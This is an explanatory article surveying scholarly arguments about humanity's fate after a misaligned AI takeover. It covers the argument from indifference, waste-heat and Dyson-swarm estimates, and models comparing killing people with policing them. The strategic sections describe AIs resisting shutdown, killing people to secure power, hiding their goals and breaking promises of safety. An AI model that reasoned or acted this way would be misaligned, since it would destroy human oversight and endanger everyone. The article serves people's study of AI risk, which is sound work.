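# What would happen to people after a misaligned AI takeover: extinction, disempowerment or preservation

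## What a takeover is, and what could become of people after it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems with their own goals seize effectively all power over Earth's civilisation against people's wishes. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about two decades over whether this could happen. What would happen to people afterwards is a separate question. Some writers expect everyone on Earth to die, while others expect many or most people to live on without any say in the future, because keeping them alive would take almost none of the new rulers' resources. Writers also discuss stranger outcomes, such as people being stored as data, or suffering on an unprecedented scale.

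In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the case for AI as a threat to human existence into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Assuming that a takeover has succeeded means accepting the first premise, which leaves the question of whether the AI systems would then destroy humanity.

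### Misalignment, superintelligence and takeover

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from the ones its developers meant it to have. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that this would include a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much. Fears of takeover concern far more serious misalignment, and Thorstad describes two forms of it. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI cares much less than it should about the disempowerment of humanity. In "rapid swamping", it may care, but another goal is strong enough to outweigh that concern. The two could lead to different fates for the survivors, because an AI of the second kind still has some concern for people, and once it has taken over, few other goals may compete with that concern.

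A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about such systems, defines it more strongly as an AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A takeover doesn't require a superintelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, note that AIs could also gain power through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people hand over control, as an army might with its drones. A weaker AI may have to kill more people in order to win.

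In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as AIs ending up with effectively all the power of the civilisation that began on Earth. The AIs must have gone egregiously against their developers' intentions, and no other group of people may be controlling them, so a general who seizes a country with AIs that obey him does not count. Greenblatt also excludes cases where AIs acquired their position by paying people for it and largely kept their side of the deals.

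### The range of fates

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints that writers often conflate. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Irreversible collapse destroys the capacity for a viable civilisation, though some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it, though people could still survive and even prosper.

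They also insist that extinction needs a separate argument, since people live across the planet in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to terrible disruption. That is a fair point about wars and accidents, but it is weaker after a takeover, when AIs with effectively all power could hunt down the last survivors or dismantle the planet. Human survival would then depend much more on the AIs' goals than on how resilient people are.

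Several other outcomes lie between these endpoints. The AIs might kill most people and leave the rest. They might keep humans in a shelter while the oceans boil outside. They might scan people's brains and either store the scans or run them as computer programs, known as uploads. They might keep people alive but alter them, for instance by rewiring every brain to approve of the AIs. Or they might cause suffering on purpose, perhaps to carry out a threat against another party that cares about humans. A single takeover could combine several of these outcomes.

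Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect everyone to die. MIRI calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, considers billions of deaths reasonably likely but far from certain. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI and the long-term future, holds that AIs could house and protect humanity using a tiny share of their resources. Christiano and Shulman set out these views in replies to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Greenblatt's view is close to Christiano's, and he puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at roughly one in four.

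### Two theses about goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against relying on a machine to see that killing people is wrong just because it is sufficiently intelligent. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Such skill can serve very different goals, just as knowing the fastest way across a city helps an ambulance driver and a getaway driver equally without changing what either wants to do. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

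The thesis can hold even if morality is not a matter of taste. Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would move any fully rational being, an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, which in their view includes the ability to examine one's own goals, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only the narrower skill of planning. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. A takeover that had already happened would weaken the objection further, because the AIs would have had whatever kind of intelligence it required and would not have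 reasoned their way out of seizing power, though they might still refuse to kill people.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful steps towards almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Hardly anybody wants to file a tax return for its own sake, for example, but people with very different aims do it because the trouble that follows from not filing would interfere with those aims. For a superintelligence, Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping its goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources it acquires. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count, so long as it had nothing better to do with them. Humans matter to such an agent as physical resources and as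 possible threats.

Thorstad thinks that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This objection to the likelihood of takeover deserves an answer, but it has less force after a takeover, when the AIs have already seized power. Even then, they may have other goals that lead them to avoid killing people. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence and doubts that it predicts much in general, but says it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would include AIs after a takeover.

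### The argument from indifference

The most famous wording of the basic argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". The standard version comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which combines the two theses with the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The argument, applied to the aftermath of a takeover, is as follows.

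1. The AIs hold effectively all power, so people cannot stop them.
2. The AIs give human welfare no weight at all, for or against.
3. Whatever the AIs do want, they can get more of it, or be surer of it, with more matter and energy.
4. Gathering matter and energy as fast as possible would kill everyone, because people are part of the stock and live off the rest of it.
5. Nobody else gives the AIs sufficient reason to hold back.
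6. Therefore everyone dies.

AIs could kill people without malice and without wanting their bodies for anything. Soares notes that if AIs enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the living world would freeze. Yudkowsky has also put the point in economic terms, saying that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost. The economist Bryan Caplan, who replied in 2016 to a list of premises that included this one, agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

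The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the AIs place no value on human lives, any gain from using up the planet, however small, is enough reason for them to do it. If they value human lives even slightly, the outcome depends on how large that gain is. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Christiano concerns the difference between these two cases.

Orthogonality alone cannot establish the premise, since it shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. Many people support the premise by arguing that most possible goals have no place for humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, traced the idea that misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity through 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, and this argument is one link in the typical chain. But developers do not pick goals at random. Bales and colleagues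 report that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replies that human intentions, training material and technical limits all constrain an AI's goals, so the goals that matter are the ones real systems will have.

Those goals might include some care for people. Soares observes that horses became far fewer after the car arrived, and that the remaining ones survive because some humans enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI with similar feelings about humans would spare them, but he thinks that instilling even a little care that lasts as the AI grows more capable is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, and that nobody can be confident an AI would end up with no care for people.

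The fifth premise fails if someone would give the AIs something in return for preserving people. The buyers could be aliens whom the AIs meet later, or parties they never meet, through acausal trade, in which each side cooperates without communicating by acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Soares grants that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, though he doubts this is what people have in mind when they ask why it would not just leave them alone. People themselves might also have something to offer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a model in which a misaligned, greedy superintelligence chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. In the model, unlimited theft reduces its later income because people flee.

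The third premise also depends on the AI wanting to grow, which it might not. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) contrast open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI with only closed-ended goals might have no use for a planet's worth of material, and another might dislike rapid change. They still expect AIs to have open-ended goals, because developers have strong incentives to build AIs that pursue them. Greenblatt gives this objection little weight for a different reason. If several AIs share power and only some want to expand, expansion happens anyway unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to prevent it, and people could still die as a side effect of whatever else the AIs were doing.

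### Three routes to death

Greenblatt lists three ways people could die, and the argument from indifference describes one of them. The first is the takeover itself. Killing large numbers of people may raise the AIs' chance of winning or help them keep power afterwards, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. The second is industrial expansion, in which the AIs or their successors boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for energy and material, and do not care enough about people to keep them alive. The third is that AIs actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely but does not dismiss it, because training data is full of humans and might give an AI preferences about them in particular.

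A slight preference for human survival could be enough to prevent the second kind of death, if sparing people takes as few resources as Greenblatt believes. It would do little to prevent the first, where the AIs may be fighting for their own position, or the third, where it would have to outweigh an opposing desire. An argument that sparing people takes few resources is therefore only part of the case that they would live.

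The third route also contradicts the premise that AIs would be indifferent to people, because an AI that gave people no weight would have no reason of its own to rewire them or make them suffer. AIs that have preferences about humans might act on them in ways that no human would choose. Evidence that AIs will care about people in some way therefore makes extinction less likely but some of the other bad fates more likely.

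### What counts as a death

Estimates of how many people would die depend on what the writer counts as death. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if it was made without the person's consent and they would object to it on reflection, but not if they agreed to it. He also counts any change made without informed consent if the person would consider it as bad as dying or if it turns them into someone extremely different. By extinction, he means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Sienicki and Sienicki use the biological definition, which gives different results in several cases.

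| What the AIs do | Sienicki and Sienicki | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every body and keep nothing | Extinction | Extinction |
| Upload everyone with their consent, then destroy the bodies | Extinction | Survival |
| Do the same to people who would object on reflection | Extinction | Extinction |
| Leave every body alive but rewire every brain to approve of the AIs | Survival | Extinction |
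| Keep some people in a shelter and let the rest die | Survival | Survival, with many deaths |

Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But if it acted on this by building copies of humans, improved to its own taste, he would still say that it had killed the originals. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

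Shulman objected in his replies to Soares that the choice of words has practical consequences, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain would mislead them if it is not, he said, much as a climate activist would mislead people by saying that one missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares answered that he means literal death, with people's bodies consumed. He agreed that he should not use the word for a humanity confined to the solar system with primitive technology, an outcome he considers improbable.

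## Physical estimates: how industrial growth could kill people, and what sparing them would cost

AIs that were indifferent to people could make Earth uninhabitable by building on it. Fairly simple physics is enough to estimate how much growth that would take and roughly how much the AIs would give up by stopping short. The sacrifice is a tiny share of everything they could eventually own. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Christiano and Greenblatt on this, but the two pairs disagree about whether AIs would spare anyone because the sacrifice is so small.

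### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If AIs release new heat on Earth, say from fusion reactors, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much. After about 13 doublings of energy use, waste heat would match absorbed sunlight, and Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Its effective temperature, the temperature of a simple radiating body that gives off the same heat, would rise by a factor of the fourth root of two, from about 255 K to 303 K. The surface is some 33 degrees warmer than the effective temperature because the atmosphere traps heat, so the average surface temperature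 would rise from about 15 °C to more than 60 °C. Extra water vapour in the air would warm it further.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2% | 1 K |
| 10 | 17% | 10 K |
| 11 | 34% | 19 K |
| 12 | 68% | 35 K |
| 13 | 137% | 61 K |

Most of the warming comes in the last few doublings of energy use. Energy use could grow more than a hundredfold and add only about a degree, but five or six more doublings would make the surface lethal. These are the temperatures at which Earth would eventually settle, since the oceans would delay the warming by years or decades.

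The timetable depends on how fast the AIs' industry grows. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled Earth-like planets whose inhabitants' energy use grows exponentially. At about 1% growth a year, such a planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star or from its own fuels. This is consistent with the calculation above, since 13 doublings at 1% a year take about 900 years. AIs with factories that build more factories could reach that point much sooner. They would need 13 years if their industry doubled every year, or 13 months if it doubled every month.

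The AIs would not run out of fuel before they overheated the planet. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on what AI could mean for animals, estimates that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen used in fusion, holds about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules of energy. That could supply as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun in about four million years. The essay also argues that heat would drive the AIs' computers off the planet, because in space they can always add more radiators. This gives some reason to hope that the AIs would leave before overheating Earth, though I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

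Indifferent AIs would leave when the heat became a problem for their machines, and many machines work at temperatures that would kill a person. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called a climate wrecked by rapid industrialisation both more important and more plausible than enclosing the Sun.

### Living things, sunlight and the planet itself

AIs could also burn plants and animals for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he did years ago, that burning the life on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy that the ground receives from sunlight in a day. The AIs could collect that energy only once, and Christiano calls the gain a rounding error. Soares argues that they could use both the biosphere and the Sun, so an indifferent AI would gather living matter if it yielded more energy than it took to gather.

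The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly all of which misses Earth. To collect it, AIs could build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of mirrors or solar panels orbiting the Sun. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute worked out a design that uses half the mass of Mercury, and *Welfare biology and AI* describes how building it would affect Earth. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, but because the industry grows exponentially, AIs move most of the material in the last four. Earth's sunlight hardly changes for 27 years and then almost vanishes. Photosynthesis stops and the surface freezes within months, though the oceans take centuries to freeze through. The collectors would give off infrared, which would soften the cold, but plants could not use it for photosynthesis. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that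 if industry grew faster, doubling every month, Mercury could be gone in about four years, provided that heat from the work did not slow it down.

A swarm further out would heat Earth instead, because it sends heat back inwards. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) models swarms of solar panels. According to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*, a complete one near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K and vaporise the oceans. Peters also describes a partial swarm, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, that would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 K.

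AIs might eventually want the planet's material too. *On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced AIs would value mass above all, as material for computers, and would take most of the Sun apart within 10,000 years. They could take Earth apart first, to power the research. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes a little over 2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's total output, so AIs with a finished swarm could supply the energy. Heat or cold would probably have killed any unprotected people long before then.

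### What Earth's sunlight is worth

Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a little under half a billionth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is the ratio of the two areas, r²/4d².

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth with the same share of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77.18. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing the loss, but that doesn't mean he will. Yudkowsky is attacking one particular argument, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

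Readers who replied to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the needy would have been right. Others answered that he chooses his causes, and that no particular stranger can count on being one of them. Another reader noted that Arnault could not afford to give everybody $77, whereas the AIs would have only one Earth to spare. These are fair points about an agent with some sympathy for people, but the argument from the size of the solar system does not show that the AIs would have any, so Yudkowsky's narrow point still holds.

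The sunlight is harder to spare than his figure suggests, because Earth moves. Over a year, the line from the Sun to Earth sweeps around the whole swarm, so the AIs would have to keep a ring clear rather than a single spot. *Welfare biology and AI* calculates that for collectors at Mercury's distance, the ring would be about 0.005° wide and take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm (one part in 25,000), nearly 100,000 times the area of the spot. Alternatively, collectors with thrusters could move aside as Earth passed, which would cut the loss to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ but add mass and building time.

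Even these figures are too low, because they treat the Sun as a point. The Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth, and such a narrow slit would expose less than 1% of its disc to Earth. For the whole disc to shine on Earth, the ring would have to take up about 0.7% of the swarm. Collectors in ordinary tilted orbits would also cross the ring twice on every circuit, so they would have to dodge anyway. The AIs could recover most of the loss by placing more collectors further out, to catch light that came through the gap and missed Earth, or they could light Earth with lamps. Either would bring the loss back towards Earth's original share, but would require more construction. The AIs would also have to maintain the swarm, since broken collectors that drifted into the gap would slowly darken the planet.

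### The price of delay

Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for the AIs of keeping people alive is delay. AIs that took care not to ruin Earth would grow a little more slowly and set out for other galaxies a little later. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach. This shrinks the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

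Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast the region of the universe we could reach is shrinking. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years. That radius falls by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. About three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach move out of reach each year. A month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion of the volume. The proportions are nearly the same for slower ships, down to about 2% of the speed of light.

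Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow the AIs by something "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Neither bases his figure on a model of the AIs' industry, and the delay depends heavily on how fast that industry grows. Suppose the AIs stopped expanding on Earth after seven doublings, when waste heat had added about a degree, and had to make the next six doublings in space. That might delay them by half a year if their industry doubled every month, or by six years if it doubled every year. Even a six-year delay would lose them only about one part in a billion of the endowment, so a patient AI could lose little by waiting even if the guesses are badly wrong.

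Three galaxies a year is still an enormous loss in absolute terms, but Ord thinks the proportion lost usually matters more. On his reasoning, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the venture even one part in five billion more likely to succeed. Bostrom (2003) reasoned similarly about humanity's own expansion, arguing that for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years. An AI with vast ambitions and no rivals might well spend longer than a year checking its plans.

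### Earth, shelters or uploads

Greenblatt compares three ways the AIs could spare people. He estimates that keeping Earth's environment intact would take the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AIs would have in the long run. Keeping people physically alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less.

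Human bodies need little energy. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky uses this figure, and so does *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, his 2025 book with Soares. That much power is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. A working shelter would need far more, for growing food, cleaning air and removing heat, but even a thousand times as much would be a small fraction of the sunlight now falling on Earth.

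This ranking means that an AI with only a very weak wish to keep people alive might not save the world they live in. We can therefore infer little about the kind of life people would have from the fact that keeping them alive would take few resources.

### From cheap to spared

Even if sparing people took few resources, AIs would do it only if they valued human survival more than those resources. If they were indifferent, it would make no difference whether it took a billionth or a trillionth of what they had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity's survival would take few resources, but accepts the same condition that the AIs must care enough not to let people die even when saving them is trivially easy. Estimates of energy or distance can't settle whether the AIs would care, or would have some outside reason to act as if they did.

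An AI that cares a little about people might still not care enough to keep them alive. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay a dollar for someone's survival. While Earth is being taken apart, air, food and a protected place to live are no longer free, and a dollar won't buy them. Sparing people also takes the largest share of the AIs' resources at the start. Human bodies need 800 gigawatts, about 4% of all the power humanity uses today, and this becomes a trivial share of the AIs' resources only after those resources have doubled many times. AIs that weigh the whole future equally can ignore this early period, but it matters to impatient ones.

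An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting than a patient one. If it discounted the future by 5% a year, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is nearly 300 million times the share of galaxies lost. Greenblatt counts an AI as impatient if it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month, so a discount rate of a few thousandths of a percent a year is enough. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to have taken over, because they would care less about gains that arrive late and would be readier to accept a deal from humans.

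AIs might also intend to spare people but fail to do it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, because even a task that needs few resources takes somebody's attention. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

Competition could give even patient AIs a reason not to delay. If several are racing and each doubles its industry every month, one that pauses for a month ends up half the size of its rivals. Others could still claim the galaxies, but the AI that paused might get few of them. Christiano thinks humanity's most likely cause of death after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs, in which a couple of days can decide who gets what. *On Eating the Sun* similarly contrasts coordinated AIs, which might avoid decisions that are hard to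 reverse, with competing ones, which have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly. An agreement to leave Earth alone would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, since no signatory would fall behind the others, but it would require at least one AI that wanted Earth left alone and some way to detect cheating.

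## Strategic reasoning: killing people to take or keep power

An AI might also kill people to stop them from acting against it, however little energy or material they use. This motive is strongest around the time of the takeover, when the AI has few resources and its position is least secure.

### The precaution argument

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might stand no chance against the AI that defeated them, but a second superintelligence with different goals could be a serious rival. The AI could watch everyone and stop any attempt, but people would keep trying to evade the surveillance, and Soares thinks killing them would be much easier. MIRI similarly argues in *The Problem* that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all its rivals for good will probably take it.

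Christiano and Shulman reply that a mature AI could make itself safe without killing anyone. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources for security and still face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Shulman suggests assigning several superintelligent police to each person. The police could also look after people's habitat and control the machinery in it. The AIs would already have secure software and robots for the rest of their society, so they would only have to make more copies.

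A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts. Divided among eight billion people, that is 48 kilowatts each, nearly 500 times the power a human body uses. Shulman thinks the police would need far less than that.

The AIs could also guard equipment instead of watching people. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and the AIs would control both after a takeover. Better algorithms might one day greatly reduce the hardware needed, but people without computers still could not build one. The kind of surveillance Soares describes is hardest if people keep their technology, and the AIs would not have to let them keep it.

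### Killing compared with policing

Let *V* be everything an AI would lose if people overthrew it or built a successful rival. If it leaves people alone, the chance of this is *p*₀. Policing lowers the chance to *p*₁ and costs the AI *c*₁. Killing lowers it to *p*₂ and costs *c*₂. The AI does better by killing than by policing if

(*p*₀ − *p*₂)*V* − *c*₂ > (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*V* − *c*₁

which simplifies to

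(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *c*₂ − *c*₁.

What the AI gives up by killing people includes anything it would lose along with them, such as their labour, and any value it places on their lives. The table leaves out the value it places on their lives, to show how much an AI would have to care about people before it chose policing. The figures for the weak AI are invented. Those for the dominant AI treat Christiano's upper limits as exact. They also assume, in the precaution argument's favour, that the AI gives up nothing by killing people and that killing them leaves no risk.

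| Share of *V* | Weak AI | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk left after policing | 10% | one billionth |
| Risk left after killing | 2% | none |
| Cost of policing | 5% | one trillionth |
| Cost of killing | 4% | nothing |
| Net gain from killing instead of policing | 9% | about one billionth |

The weak AI would spare people only if it valued their lives at more than 9% of everything at stake, while the dominant AI would spare them if it valued their lives at just over a billionth of that.

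Killing people is still the better option for the AI in both columns, so the fact that policing them would take few resources does not protect them from an AI that gives them no weight. Soares offers precaution as a reason for killing in addition to the AI's use for people's energy and material, and says the two together make the outcome overdetermined. But for a dominant AI, the two reasons together amount to very little. Leaving Earth habitable would probably also take less than a billionth of its resources, so an AI that valued people slightly more than the resources needed to police them and keep Earth habitable would have neither reason to kill them.

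### Why weaker AIs may kill more people

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would have more difficulty making victory nearly certain without killing them. He thinks the takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. Excluding worlds where industrial expansion causes extinction, he guesses that it would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. Killing people might also be its only reliable way to stop them being dangerous.

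In a simple model, even a small risk of being shut down can give an AI a strong reason to confront people. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns a reward *r* in each period and values each period's reward 1% less than the one before. If it complies with people, they have a 1% chance of shutting it down in every period, so its expected reward is *r*/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50*r*. If it confronts them, it gives up the current period's reward but can never be shut down afterward, which is worth 99*r* minus any other losses from the confrontation. It therefore confronts people if those losses are less than about 49*r*.

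Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, and that an AI that fails gets nothing. Even if the fighting itself caused the AI no losses, it would need a better than 51% chance of winning to prefer fighting, so an AI with a 45% chance would comply. If it could raise its chance to 60% by killing many people, fighting would be worth 59*r*, and an indifferent AI would fight and kill them.

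In the same model, the AI has much less reason to confront people after a takeover. If the chance of a shutdown falls below about one in 10,000 per period, confrontation isn't worth even the one period of reward the AI gives up for it. Confrontation in the model also only removes people's power to switch the AI off. Policing would do that too, so the AI in the model has a reason to disarm people but no particular reason to kill them.

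An AI that doubts it would win is also less eager to fight, as Shulman (2010) pointed out in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He argued that an AI would compare the results it expects from cooperation and from aggression, including the chance of failure. A weak AI might then do best to wait until it could win easily, and a takeover by a patient AI could be much less bloody.

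A misaligned AI might not be able to wait. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains why in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which applies a standard model of war to AIs with roughly human-level power. In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. If each has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original pot from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

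A peaceful deal between people and AIs is hard to keep because the AIs are getting stronger. People can foresee that AIs that accept an even split today will be able to demand more later, so they have a reason to attack while they still might win. The AIs can foresee this too and strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, because gradual shifts in power leave more room for bargaining. An AI could therefore end up fighting while it still needs to kill many people to win.

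Such a war could also be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare each other's civilians and cities to protect their own. AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Neither side may be that confident without familiar limits that each expects the other to respect.

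Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs that are vastly stronger than people, because the stronger side would then lose almost nothing by fighting. He compares that case to a person stepping on an anthill. Such a large gap in power removes the stronger side's ordinary reasons to make peace, but also most of its reasons to kill out of fear.

AIs that never take over could still cause some of the deaths. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may well lack the means, so many worlds with an all-powerful AI would already have seen a failed attempt. Greenblatt adds that the danger grows with the number of rogue AIs, since only one of them would need to benefit from mass death. For this reason, he thinks delaying a takeover could save lives even if it doesn't prevent one. An AI that gains only partial power may also kill most people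 afterwards to secure its position.

### Wars between AIs

Christiano thinks wars between powerful AIs are the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A lead of a few days could decide such a war. If two otherwise equal AIs were each doubling their industry every month, a two-day lead would make one's industry about 5% larger, which could be enough to win a close war, and the winner might keep everything.

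A powerful AI at war would resemble the weak one in the table, because providing food, electricity and guards for eight billion people could take a noticeable share of the resources it has for fighting in a given month. Even an AI that was fond of people could sacrifice them if it expected to lose otherwise to a rival that cared less about them. People who worked for one side would also be targets for the other.

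Soares replied that he does not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage, which would keep any such conflict short. If he is right, fewer people would die in wars between AIs, and the winner would soon have little to fear from the survivors. That would weaken two of the strategic reasons for killing people, though he expects them to die anyway because the AI won't care about them.

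Rivalry between AIs wouldn't necessarily help people. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects competing AIs to cooperate against humans, and compares them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples. AIs could agree to divide the world and leave people out of the negotiations. Others in the discussion doubted that AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people.

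### Reasons to keep people alive for a time

An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably destroy itself because, as AI Impacts, a research group on the long-term effects of AI, points out, people run the power stations, repair the grid and make the spare parts. The specialised chips in data centres last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers. An AI with long-term goals would want to be sure it could do this work itself before it killed the people who do it now.

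Suppose the weak AI in the table would lose 19% of what was at stake by killing people, rather than 4%, because it would also lose human workers. Policing people would then leave it 6 percentage points better off than killing them. But the AI would need only some people, such as engineers, miners and those who feed them. They might be safe while nearly everyone else was not.

AI Impacts adds that an AI could practise these jobs in advance, though people would more easily notice it learning to make chips than lying about its goals. After a successful takeover, the AI could train replacements for human workers openly. A reader of the post complained that it overstated the AI's difficulties by not looking for ways round them, and that the interesting question was how long an AI would need people. The post doesn't estimate this. The lifetime of the chips gives a rough sense of how soon the AI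 would need new ones, but a large stockpile would let it wait longer.

People might also be useful as allies. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer of them could help an AI keep human supporters through a transitional period. People who expect to live also have less reason to fight to the end, so an AI could reduce resistance by letting them surrender. But this only requires them to believe they will be safe. Once they can no longer resist, the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise to spare them, unless others are watching how it treats them.

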